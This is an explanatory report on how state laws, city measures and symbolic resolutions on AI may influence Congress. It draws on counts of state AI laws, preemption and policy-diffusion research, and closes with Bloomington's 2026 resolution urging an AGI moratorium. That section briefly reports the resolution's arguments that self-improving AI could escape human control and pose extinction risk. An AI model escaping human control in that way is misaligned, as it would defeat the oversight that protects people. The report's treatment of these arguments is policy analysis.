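# How State, Local and Symbolic AI Measures Influence AI Legislation in Congress

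## What states and cities can do about AI, and how Congress can respond

Congress makes law for the whole United States, while state legislatures, county boards and city councils make law for their own territory. All of them have taken up artificial intelligence (AI). The states have enacted hundreds of AI laws and Congress only a few, and some cities have voted for AI measures they have no power to enforce.

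Whether a subnational measure (any action by a state, county or city government) changes what Congress does depends partly on the kind of measure and partly on how Congress works. A city council resolution asking the federal government to regulate the most powerful AI systems places no new duty on companies. The city's member of Congress might mention it at a hearing, or a Senate aide might copy a paragraph of it into a draft bill, but it might also go unread. Congress may or may not respond to a state law with fines either, but companies care about the outcome and have lobbyists to try to influence it.

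### From statutes to letters

A statute is a law that a state legislature enacts, normally with the governor's signature. One AI example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers of the largest models to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). A city's equivalent is an ordinance. Cleveland has created an Office of Urban AI through legislation and temporarily banned new data-center development while it reviews its zoning rules, according to *Local Leaders Navigate AI Governance, Infrastructure and Community Conversations* (Jordan, 2026), written for the National League of Cities.

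Many more bills fail than pass. Maine's legislators approved a pause on data-center building, but a veto blocked it (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). A failed bill has no legal force, but anyone can still reuse its wording. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, studied 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025 with Brown University researchers. It says AI proposals often borrow and refine one another's language.

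A resolution is a formal statement that a council or legislature votes on, usually without the force of law. One example is Bloomington's resolution on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A memorial is a resolution that a state legislature addresses to Congress or the president as a petition. A legislature that had passed a chatbot law might use one to ask Congress not to override that law. State officials can also write to Congress without a vote. In September 2023, the attorneys general of all 50 states signed a letter asking Congress to set up an expert commission on how offenders use AI to exploit children.

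A measure is symbolic if it states a position or makes a request but imposes no enforceable duty that is currently in effect. A measure's form is a poor guide to whether it is binding, because even a statute may require nothing. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counts 144 AI laws for that year. Nearly a fifth of them (27) contain no mandates. These laws set up a study task force, for example, or permit the testing of self-driving cars. Another 22 bind only government bodies in their own use of AI, and 28 put specific mandates on private companies that build or deploy it. The remaining 67 penalize particular uses, above all deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

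How symbolic a measure is also depends on circumstances outside its text. If a city bans data centers where no developer wants to build, its ordinance is as enforceable as Cleveland's but nearly symbolic. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, binds no one until January 1, 2027, but it would be odd to call it symbolic when that date is fixed and weeks away. Even a resolution has some force, at least within city government, if it instructs departments to stop buying a product.

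A binding law gives the people it affects a reason to lobby Congress. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology and communications firms, complained on December 1 that inconsistent state AI laws raise compliance costs, and called for "a consistent national approach". A resolution imposes no such costs, so if a purely symbolic measure influences Congress at all, it must do so through persuasion or publicity.

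### How many measures there are

Every total depends on how the counter defines AI legislation. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) reports the largest recent figures, which come from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association. An NCSL policy associate gave an Arizona House committee a rounder number for 2025 that included the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*.

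MultiState also counts a broad range of measures, including those on study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition, according to its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Stanford HAI counts a state law only if the final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Brennen's Center on Technology Policy at New York University counts data-center laws separately from AI laws. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, reported much smaller numbers for the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *States Have Introduced 260 AI-Related Bills So Far This Year* (2025).

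| Who counted | Introduced in 2025 | Enacted in 2025 | Introduced in 2026 | Enacted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL, in Citizen Portal and Niparko | over 1,200 | – | 1,539 | 280 |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | – | – |
| Stanford HAI | – | 150 | – | – |
| New York University, in Brennen | – | 159, plus 37 on data centers | – | 109, plus 28 on data centers, by July 1 |
| Brookings, in PYMNTS | 260 by the end of June | 22 by the end of June | – | – |

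Counts of the laws enacted in all of 2025 agree fairly well, at around 150. But the definition used can change the count a lot. Brookings found 22 laws in the same half-year for which Brennen's center found 121.

NCSL's count of 280 enacted laws in 2026, up from 150, is not good evidence that state lawmaking on AI nearly doubled in a year. Brennen found the states slightly behind the previous year's pace on July 1, when 29 of them had enacted an AI law, compared with 39 a year earlier. California had not yet acted, but by mid-September its governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, and others awaited his decision, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Late signings explain part of the gap between NCSL's and Brennen's findings, and NCSL's wider definition probably explains much of the rest.

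Congress has enacted far less. Stanford HAI counts 25 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2025, treating a large package with several AI provisions as one law. Counts of introduced bills are rougher. MultiState found 107 AI bills before Congress in 2024, and *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported "dozens" across the two chambers in September. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selection of federal bills by the law firm Steptoe, listed only one as enacted by August 3, 2026: the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without the subject's consent. The tracker omits AI provisions in larger bills, such as those in the 2026 defense authorization act on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy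 Roundup*).

### The path of a bill through Congress

If a state or city did influence Congress, the effect could appear at several stages of lawmaking. Members might start talking about a problem they used to ignore. A committee might hold a hearing, often after a member has introduced a bill. The committee might vote on the bill, and the full House or Senate might pass it. If both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, the bill becomes law. The federal agenda is the set of issues to which Congress gives hearings, bills, floor time and votes.

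AI has reached every one of these points, but unevenly. Attention is easiest to see in the hearings. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump followed the arrival of ChatGPT and similar products in late 2022, so state action may not have caused it. A new technology can draw the attention of a city council and a Senate committee in the same month, even if neither has noticed the other.

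A single member of Congress can introduce a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have one that would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress passes certain safeguards, and in August Steptoe still listed it as only introduced. By then, two other bills had each passed one chamber. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026, and the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that includes rules for chatbots, passed the House in June.

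Most bills die without anyone voting them down. The majority party chairs every committee, and a chair who dislikes a bill, or is busy, can leave it off the schedule. In March 2026 the White House gave Congress a blueprint for federal AI legislation, but The Center Square reported that no such framework had left committee in either chamber by August. Two attempts at a national privacy law failed in typical ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that one cleared its committee in 2022 and went no further. The other's markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, was canceled in a dispute over whether individuals could sue. That bill then expired, as every bill that has not become law does when a two-year Congress ends.

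A bill that survives committee needs floor time, which the majority's leaders control, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 votes. Senators can debate a bill indefinitely unless three-fifths of the chamber votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block most legislation. Certain budget bills are exempt and pass by simple majority, so in 2025 Republican senators tried to put a ban on state AI laws into one, but the Senate removed it. Supporters of a provision can also get around the 60-vote obstacle by attaching it to a bill that has to pass, such as the yearly defense act.

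Most bills also fail in the states, where MultiState estimates that fewer than 15% of bills on any subject become law. A federal bill that copies a state law and then stalls is therefore weak evidence that Congress rejected the idea, since it may have stalled only because most bills do.

The majority party in each chamber of Congress runs its committees. Republicans hold both chambers in early December 2026, but Democrats won both in the November 3 elections (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*) and will take over when the new Congress begins in January 2027. They will have at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Democratic chairs will then choose which AI bills get a hearing, including any that their home states inspired. With 54 senators,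 Democrats would still need six Republicans to end a debate. President Donald Trump can also veto what they pass, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members vote.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Congress can override a state law, an option it does not have with a resolution. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute can displace state law on the same subject. This is called preemption. How much state law the statute displaces depends mostly on whether Congress writes its rule as a floor or a ceiling.

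A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, and Congress later requires them to report to a federal agency within 15 days. A company discovers an incident at noon on March 1. If the federal rule is a floor, the company must report to the state by noon on March 4 and to the federal agency by March 16. If it is a ceiling, the state's 72-hour deadline no longer applies, and the company can wait until March 16 to report.

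Both versions at first help a neighboring state with no AI law, because they give its residents a 15-day rule. The ceiling hurts that state only if it later decides that 15 days is too slow. This is one reason states with strong laws tend to have more to lose from a ceiling than states without them.

Congress may also write nothing about preemption and leave the question to the courts. In the invented case, the company could meet both deadlines, so the state's rule would have a good chance of surviving, though the company might argue that it frustrates Congress's purpose. Congress can also preempt only some state laws. According to Steptoe's summary, the NO FAKES Act of 2026, a bill on AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, would override state laws on the subject except for claims that state law already allowed on January 2, 2025. Finally, Congress can bar states from regulating without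 setting a federal rule, as the 2025 proposal would have done for AI.

Preemption makes a state's influence on Congress harder to measure, because a federal bill can take wording from a state's statute and also void that statute.

A president cannot override state AI laws alone. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband money from states with laws it considered "onerous". The order did not repeal any state law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes in its account of the American rules that state AI laws generally remain in force unless Congress acts. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) likewise concluded that only Congress can fully stop their growth.

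## What research says about whether Congress follows the states

In 1932, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" and try out policies without risk to the rest of the country. When one state tries a policy, others often enact it too, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024). Political scientists call this policy diffusion. They have studied it among the states since the 1960s, but have done much less work on whether Congress also adopts policies the states have tried.

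In *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, Matthews and Boehmke (2026) reviewed 25 years of articles from a journal on state politics and argued that diffusion requires "demonstrable influence," meaning that one government's choice raises or lowers the odds that another will act the same way. Two states that pass chatbot laws in the same spring may not meet this test, because both may be reacting to one news story. Researchers often don't check for influence. Of the 79 articles in the review, 30 were about why governments adopt policies but included no measure of what other governments had done.

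### Four ways a policy can spread

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) describes four ways a policy can spread from one government to another. A government may learn from another's experience that the policy works. It may be in economic competition and worry that businesses or customers will move next door. It may imitate a government it admires without much thought for results. Or a more powerful government may coerce it, for instance by threatening to withhold highway money. Shipan and Volden compare learning to a child avoiding a stove after seeing someone burned, and imitation to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

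Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms on the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, using three kinds of antismoking rules. When they tested one mechanism at a time, the odds that a city would adopt a rule rose 49% for each additional tenth of the state's population already living under a local version, and tripled if the nearest larger city had the rule. When they put all four into the same model, the larger city's rule raised the odds by only about 58%, because much of what had looked like imitation of a big city was learning from cities in general. Leaving out other explanations can badly inflate an estimate of influence.

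Coercion had the largest effect. A state antismoking law cut the odds of a matching city law by 26%, and a state law that preempted local rules cut them by 94%. Shipan and Volden also describe an unusual case in North Carolina, where the legislature gave localities three months to pass their own rules before preemption took effect. Localities had passed 16 rules before then and passed 89 in those three months, so the prospect of preemption can evidently prompt local lawmaking.

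These mechanisms fit cities and states better than Congress. A state cannot coerce Congress. Competition also applies less well, since a company that leaves California for Texas is still in the United States. Imitation in the smoking study meant small cities copying big ones, and Congress has no larger American government to copy. The remaining mechanism is learning, and Congress could learn a good deal from 50 state legislatures.

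Many state AI laws are too new to have results that Congress can learn from. Congress can learn about the politics sooner, including whether a governor signed the bill, how hard companies fought it, and whether voters cared. It can learn less from symbolic measures. Matthews and Boehmke cite a 2022 study by Pollert and Mooney, which found that lawmakers took in practical lessons about a policy's design and pitfalls but not symbolic gestures.

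### The usual statistical model

To measure influence among states, most researchers use event history analysis. They record whether each state adopted the policy in each year, and drop a state from the data once it has adopted. They then estimate how a state's chance of adopting in a given year depends on its own traits, such as its ideology or its legislature's resources, and on how many of its peers already have the policy.

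The usual formula works with the log odds of adoption, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of adopting in a given year. Take an invented state whose own traits put its log odds at −4, and suppose that the share of its neighbors with the law has a weight of 2:

log odds = −4 + 2 × (share of neighbors with the law)

| Neighbors with the law | Chance of adopting in a year | Chance of adopting within ten years |
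|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 17% |
| Half | 4.7% | 38% |
| All | 11.9% | 72% |

The last column assumes that nothing else changes over the decade. The weight of 2 is realistic for at least one policy. In *Top-Down Federalism*, McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015) estimated the effect of neighboring states on state restrictions on smoking in restaurants at 2.06, using 807 yearly observations.

This method can't be used on Congress, because there is only one Congress, and it provides only one observation a year on each subject. For intimate deepfakes, the data would show no federal law each year through 2024 and one in 2025, when the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. The number of states with deepfake laws rose over that period, but so did the quality of image generators and the amount of press coverage, and any of the three would fit the data equally well. Separating them would require comparing Congress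 with a similar legislature that faced the same technology but fewer state laws, and none exists.

Researchers have got around this by studying attention instead of adoption. Congress holds hearings on many topics every year, so they can count hearings by topic and check whether the topics that got more attention in the states one year got more in Congress the next. Twelve topics over four years give 48 observations instead of four. But this method only measures what Congress talks about, so it could show no state influence even if Congress copied half its laws from the states.

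### How an issue reaches the agenda

Lawmakers face more problems than they have time to address, and agenda-setting research studies how some problems get their attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently of one another. The first is problems that officials have noticed, often after a disaster or a striking statistic. The second is policies, the proposals that specialists keep refining whether or not anyone wants them yet. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups. Kingdon argued that an issue has its best chance of being taken up when all three come together, usually for a short time, and somebody is ready to connect them.

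On this account, a state statute is most useful to Congress as a policy, because it is a finished text that has already gotten through one legislature and its lobbyists, and an aide can use it when a scandal breaks. A resolution offers no such text, but it can add something to the politics by showing that people somewhere care, and it may bring a problem to a member's notice.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), found that policy on an issue tends to stay the same for years and then change in a burst. Change often comes when advocates who keep losing in one place take the issue to another where officials are friendlier, a tactic known as venue shopping. Shipan and Volden saw hints of this in their smoking data. Cities were somewhat more likely to restrict smoking where the tobacco lobby was strong in the state capital, and health advocates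 there may have given up on the state and turned to city governments instead.

Groups can also take a dispute from the states to the federal level. *Courts-First Federalism* describes how the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, uses state laws to get cases before sympathetic federal courts. Activists who can't get a congressional hearing may turn to California's government, and companies that lose there may turn to the federal government.

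Venue shopping makes the numbers hard to interpret. If advocates turn to the states because Congress has refused to act, then a surge in state laws is partly an effect of federal inaction, and states may be busiest on the subjects where Congress is most deadlocked.

### The test of the 1990s

Lowery, Gray and Baumgartner (2008), in *Policy Attention in State and Nation*, examined whether state attention affects federal attention in the short run. They considered three possibilities. Both levels might respond to the same events at the same time. State activity might substitute for federal activity, so that Congress does less on a topic the states have covered. Or it might stimulate federal activity, so that Congress takes up a topic in the year after the states do.

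The researchers counted the bills introduced in all 50 state legislatures from 1995 to 1999 on 12 topics, including health, insurance, education and utilities. They counted a bill again each time a legislature revised it, reasoning that a bill that is advancing attracts more attention. For Congress, they counted hearings on the same topics through 2000. They then compared the yearly percentage changes, which gave them 36 to 48 observations, depending on the version of the test.

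Lowery and colleagues found no support for any of the three possibilities. The link between state bills and federal hearings was not statistically significant in the same year or a year later, even at a lenient threshold. Weighting each state by the size of its economy, on the theory that Congress pays more attention to larger economies such as California's, did not reveal a link either. They concluded that it was "far from clear that anyone in Washington is listening". The abstract of their 2011 published version also reports little evidence of state influence.

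The study's samples were small and its estimates very imprecise. In the study's fullest model, a 10% rise in state bills on a topic was associated with a 6% rise in hearings the next year, which would be a sizeable effect if it were real. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of over 20%, and the estimate was negative in another version of the model. The study therefore did not establish an effect or rule one out.

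The categories are also broad. "Health" covers topics from nursing homes to abortion, so a burst of state lawmaking on one narrow subject would hardly show up in it. AI bills would be scattered over several of the 12 topics. A one-year delay may also be too short. Lowery and colleagues raise the possibility that members of Congress who once served in a state legislature can bring its concerns to Congress many years later.

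In a more recent study, *Laboratories of Politics* (2023), the political scientist Alex Garlick reached the opposite conclusion, that policy attention does diffuse from the states up to Congress. The disagreement need not mean that either study is wrong. A study with a few dozen observations could easily miss a real but moderate effect, and Congress may have changed since the 1990s, when it still passed major domestic laws fairly often. The choice of measure also matters. Committee chairs decide on hearings and hold a limited number of them, while any member can introduce a bill, so state influence should appear in bills before it appears in hearings.

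Examples of federal programs that started in a state don't show how often Congress follows the states, because they leave out the state programs that Congress ignored. Anyone who starts from successful federal programs and looks backward will nearly always find a state that acted first. People who work with state governments can name many such programs, so they tend to find the negative result hard to believe. *State Laboratories and National Policy Reforms*, an opinion column in Governing, correctly cites federal highways, special education and air quality standards as examples.

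A fairer count would start with state policies and track how many the federal government later took up. Lowery and colleagues cite one such count, a 2001 dissertation by Stacey Hunter Hecht, which found that the federal government later took up nearly 60% of the states' welfare experiments from 1978 to 1996. That suggests much more state influence than their own results do. The two findings fit together if states have more influence over the content of a federal law than over whether Congress considers the subject. Congress already saw welfare as an issue, but it used the states' experiments when it rewrote the program in 1996, partly for the details and partly for political cover. AI looks similar, since Congress was already holding many hearings on it by 2023. If the states affect federal AI law, the effect is more likely to show up in the wording of bills than in the number of hearings.

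### Influence from Washington to the states

The evidence that federal activity influences the states is stronger. Baumgartner, Gray and Lowery (2009), in *Federal Policy Activity and the Mobilization of State Lobbying Organizations*, used similar data on hearings and state bills and found that federal activity on a topic brings more lobbying groups into the state capitals. This makes the null result of their other study a little more informative, because a comparable method did detect an effect of federal activity on the states.

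McCann and colleagues studied whether Congress can influence states merely by discussing a subject. They counted 98 days of hearings and 403 bills on tobacco and health between 1975 and 2000, a period in which 40 states restricted smoking in government buildings and 32 in restaurants. On average, a busier year in Congress did not make states more likely to act the year after, but the effect varied with legislatures' resources. In states with well-paid, well-staffed legislatures, such as California's, one additional four-day hearing in Congress raised the odds of a restaurant law by about half. In states whose legislatures had the fewest resources, the odds went down, perhaps because lawmakers there expected Congress to handle the problem.

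The same study also found that states were more likely to adopt smoking policies in years when Congress was active on smoking, in addition to any delayed effect. This result is less prominent in the study but more relevant here. McCann and colleagues interpret it as both levels of government responding to the same pressures at once. ChatGPT's release could easily have put similar pressure on both to act on AI.

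Research on other subjects also finds that national politics influences the states. *Vertical Diffusion and the Policy-Making Process* (Karch, 2012) traced state bills on embryonic stem cell research from 1999 to 2008 and found that national debate, including a televised address by President George W. Bush, prompted more of them. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports on 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. It found that state legislators often shifted to topics that members of Congress were discussing. They also followed their own constituents, especially committed partisans, but presidents and national news outlets had little influence on them.

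When a state law appears to have inspired a federal one, the idea may originally have come from Congress. The state law's sponsor may have taken it from a congressional hearing or from a federal bill that died in committee.

### Direct appeals to Congress

States can also lobby the federal government directly. In *The Effectiveness of Intergovernmental Lobbying Mechanisms in the American Federal System*, Gollob and Leckrone (2012) surveyed state legislators in Alaska, Massachusetts, South Dakota, Virginia and Washington in 2009. The legislators rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how often they used five ways of reaching the federal government and how well each one worked.

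| Way of reaching Washington | How often used | How effective |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the state's members of Congress | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Working with the state's own office in Washington | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Working with associations of state officials | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Working with interest groups | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Sending a memorial to Congress | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Memorials came last on both counts, yet about half of the legislators who answered had introduced at least one in a two-year session. Leckrone and Gollob's earlier study, *Telegrams to Washington* (2010), counted 4,119 memorials from 1987 to 2006, or roughly four per state per year. Legislators told Gollob and Leckrone that officials in Washington pay memorials little attention. Some still saw them as a way to put the state's view into the *Congressional Record* or to support lobbying already under way. One thought a memorial might affect the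 agenda if "a critical mass of states" asked for the same thing.

Memorials once carried more weight, or at least state legislatures thought they did. Until 1913 legislatures chose U.S. senators, and some tried to instruct them how to vote. After voters began electing senators directly, legislatures could only make requests.

The survey is thin evidence. Only 105 legislators replied, about one in six of those who received it, and they were rating their own letters. The survey did not include the members of Congress who received those letters. Still, senders would probably overrate their letters, if anything, so a score of 1.9 is not encouraging. A city council is probably in a weaker position than a state legislature because it speaks for fewer voters. Its best route may be a conversation with the local member of Congress, which scored highest in the survey, and a resolution can at least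 provide the occasion for one.

### Companies as the link between state and federal law

In *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman argue that state climate laws can influence Congress by changing what companies want from it, even if no member of Congress has read those laws. Companies normally oppose new regulation at every level. Once a few states regulate, however, a company that sells nationwide has to follow several sets of rules or follow the strictest one everywhere. It then starts to prefer a single federal rule, especially a mild one that overrides the states, and the industry goes from blocking federal law to asking for it. State action therefore affects both when Congress acts and the form of the law, because the companies want it to preempt state rules.

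In the 1960s, when California was setting its own exhaust standards and other states were considering theirs, carmakers accepted a federal standard that overrode those of every state except California. Shipan and Volden describe a similar strategy by the tobacco industry, which deliberately got state legislatures to preempt city smoking rules that it could not defeat locally.

The best statistical evidence that state law changes behavior in Congress comes from marijuana. Trachtman (2021), in *Laboratories of Power*, argues that the usual view of states as laboratories overlooks how state laws affect interest groups. After Colorado and Washington legalized recreational marijuana in 2012, the industry's revenue grew from $3.5 billion in 2014 to over $13.5 billion in 2019. Its federal lobbying spending rose from $45,000 in 2012 to $6 million in 2019. Senator Cory Gardner of Colorado had shown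 little earlier interest in marijuana, but he later sponsored marijuana bills and threatened to hold up judicial nominees until he was promised that the federal government would leave the industry alone.

One senator's case proves little, and broader evidence is hard to interpret because a liberal state may both legalize marijuana and elect members who favor it. Trachtman addressed this by looking at states that allow citizens to pass laws by ballot initiative, mostly because of reforms in the early 1900s. These states were much more likely to legalize marijuana, but before the wave of legalization began, having ballot initiatives was unrelated to how a state's members of Congress behaved on the issue. Members from initiative states became more favorable afterward, and the most likely reason is legalization itself. Trachtman concludes that state legalization caused greater support for reform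 in Congress.

The parallel with AI is inexact. Marijuana companies lobbied the federal government because federal law made their business illegal, while AI companies lobby it because state laws bind them and federal law mostly doesn't. Both industries face a conflict between state and federal policy. Trachtman also studied rooftop solar companies, which faced no federal ban and focused on lobbying other state governments.

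If the argument holds, one strict AI law in a big market may send companies to Congress when a hundred mild ones might not. State laws may also lead Congress to pass an act that cancels them. A weak point in the argument is that companies might not want a federal rule at all. They may prefer to ask Congress to bar state laws without replacing them, or to challenge the laws in court. State action would then lead to a dispute at the federal level but no federal standard.

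### Symbols and reassurance

A resolution might also backfire. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that much of what governments do serves to reassure people. In his account, a broad, unorganized public worries about a problem, officials pass something with an impressive name, and the public calms down. Meanwhile, organized groups, which follow the details, get what they want in how the law is written and enforced. He meant regulatory statutes as much as ceremonial gestures.

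Edelman's account suggests that a city's resolution on AI could satisfy the activists who campaigned for it, which would reduce the pressure on Congress. Agenda-setting theory suggests that the resolution could give them a victory to publicize and give the local member of Congress a reason to return their calls. Both are plausible, and the outcome probably depends on whether the activists keep campaigning. Edelman is right if they stop after the vote, but if they take the resolution to 50 more councils, as supporters of a nuclear weapons freeze did in the early 1980s, they may build the critical mass that the state legislator in the survey had in mind.

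### Four tests of influence

None of these studies can show whether a particular state law or city resolution influenced a particular bill in Congress. That requires examining the individual case. It helps to check whether the state or local measure came first, whether the federal bill borrows its text, what reasons lawmakers gave, and whether something else could explain the bill. These tests can be applied separately to each stage of a bill, since a state law might explain why a senator introduced it but not why it passed.

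Checking whether a state or local measure came before the federal action is mainly useful for ruling influence out. A state proposal first made public in June cannot have inspired a federal bill introduced in March, although it might still affect whether the bill passes. The relevant date is when the proposal became public, which can be well before it became law. Coming first is very weak evidence of influence, because state legislators introduce so many AI bills that nearly any federal bill will resemble an earlier state one.

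Borrowed text is wording in a federal bill that matches a state measure too closely for chance, such as an unusual definition, an arbitrary number, or a list of exceptions in the same order. Ordinary legal phrases don't count. Borrowed text is the best evidence that whoever drafted the federal bill worked from the state's text, though both drafters may have copied from a third party, such as an advocacy group with a model bill. It also doesn't show that Congress would otherwise have ignored the subject, because a senator who had already decided to legislate might borrow a good existing draft. A lack of shared wording is weak evidence against influence, because Congress has professional drafters who rewrite what members bring them, and a bill to override a state law responds to that law without repeating any of it.

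Lawmakers give their reasons in hearings, floor speeches, committee reports and press releases. These records can show that a sponsor knew about a state's law or that a committee considered the burden of conflicting state laws. But politicians pick the reasons that will persuade. A member may cite a state law to make an old idea look tried and safe, and few will say in public that a lobbyist talked them into a bill. A member's silence about a measure doesn't prove that it had no influence either, particularly if it was a small city's resolution that the member may have heard of but had no reason to mention.

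The test of rival causes is to look for anything else that could have led Congress to do the same thing, such as a scandal, a new product, a campaign by parents or a request from the White House. It is the hardest of the four tests and the most important, as the shrinking neighbor effect in the smoking study shows. The best way to apply it is to find a comparison. One is between members from states with the law and members from states without it, as in the marijuana study. Another is between how fast Congress moved on this harm and how fast it moved on a similar harm that no state had acted on. A good comparison can make state influence much more or less believable, but it can't settle the question, because nobody can list every other possible cause. Some apparent rivals are also ways that state laws influence Congress. If companies lobbied for a federal bill because a state had started to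 fine them, the state's law reached Congress through their lobbying.

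## Bloomington's resolution on existential risk

On June 10, 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 9–0 to urge the federal government to halt development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The council defined AGI as AI that would match and then surpass human thinking in every domain. The council has no power over federal law or over what AI companies do in other cities, so the vote was purely symbolic.

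Bloomington is a city of about 80,000 people and the home of Indiana University. Council member Dave Rollo wrote the resolution, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards*. His first attempt, in 2023, failed.

### What the council asked for

The Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks elected officials at every level to learn about AI and its hazards, including catastrophic risk. It asks other local governments to join Bloomington in raising awareness and developing "shared democratic safeguards". It asks federal representatives to find out how serious the existential threat from AGI is and whether people could control an AI much more intelligent than themselves. It also asks them to impose a moratorium on developing AGI unless it is guaranteed not to pose an extinction risk,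 and to seek international agreements so that the same rules apply worldwide.

The council gave an order only to its own clerk, who had to send copies of the resolution to both chambers of the Indiana legislature, the governor, the state's members of Congress and the president. The resolution was in effect a city's version of a memorial. In June, nine of Indiana's eleven members of Congress were Republicans. They included Senator Todd Young, one of four senators who led a bipartisan working group on AI in 2023, so at least one recipient already knew the subject well.

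The request for a moratorium is too vague to serve as a draft law, so a Senate aide who liked the idea would have to write nearly all of the bill. The council did not say who would guarantee that AGI was safe, how anyone would know that a company was developing it, or what the penalty would be. No engineer can guarantee that a new technology poses no risk at all, so the moratorium would be permanent if read literally.

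### The evidence in the preamble

The resolution opens with 18 recitals, the "whereas" clauses in which a council gives its reasons. The first few state that AI is improving very fast and that companies are competing to build AGI. They add that an AI that writes its own code might keep improving without human guidance, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system would share human aims. The remaining recitals mostly cite warnings from well-known people, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. One cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, of a 25% chance of catastrophe. The last cites a news report that Anthropic had called for a global pause on the most powerful systems, five days before the council voted.

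Several details in the resolution are wrong. The first recital gives the growth in computing power used to train AI as 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2019, with a doubling every 3.43 months. Its source is an OpenAI article from May 2018, which could not have covered 2019. The figures are also inconsistent. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, which would take a little over five years at that pace, while seven years would give an increase of about 24 million-fold. The recital also describes this as growth in AI's "training capabilities", but OpenAI measured only the computing power used in training.

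The council also misdated the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk to May 20, 2023, although its own footnote gives the correct date, May 30. It dated an open letter against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to September 2025, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released it in October. The next recital presents an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as a response to that letter, but he published it in March 2023 in response to an earlier letter from the same institute. This looks like an editing slip, since Rollo's 2023 draft put the essay right after the letter it answered, and the new recitals separated them.

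None of this undermines the main argument, which depends on expert warnings that the council mostly reported accurately. But a congressional aide who checked the footnotes would trust the document less.

### Why the first version failed

Rollo's first attempt, the *Resolution on the Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomington Common Council, 2023), also called for a federal moratorium on developing AGI. The council debated it for about an hour on July 26, 2023, according to its minutes (Bloomington Common Council, 2023), and then Rollo withdrew it.

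About six hours before that meeting, according to the B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*, the council's attorney passed on Indiana University's concern about "potential impacts to technology-related research funding". A university vice provost attended but did not speak. The president of the local economic development corporation told the meeting that Bloomington could lead on AI by working with the university's researchers instead of just calling for a moratorium. A former mayor, by then at a local business organization, wrote to Rollo that he was "not sure this resolution sends a very good message."

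Council member Steve Volan cited the university's message as a reason to doubt that the state would act on the resolution. He also found the text vague and was more worried about biased decisions by AI. Jim Sims liked the idea but thought the university and local technology firms should have been involved, and Rollo admitted that he had not discussed the text with either. Kate Rosenbarger would not support it, and Isabel Piedmont-Smith was undecided. Rollo needed five votes, but only Susan Sandberg clearly backed him. When Volan asked whether any other locality had passed something similar, Rollo said he knew of none.

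This debate suggests that symbolic measures are not always as harmless as they are usually thought to be. The resolution would not have cut research funding, but the university evidently feared that funders might notice it. If other universities share that fear, college towns may find such resolutions harder to pass than their politics would suggest.

### What had changed by 2026

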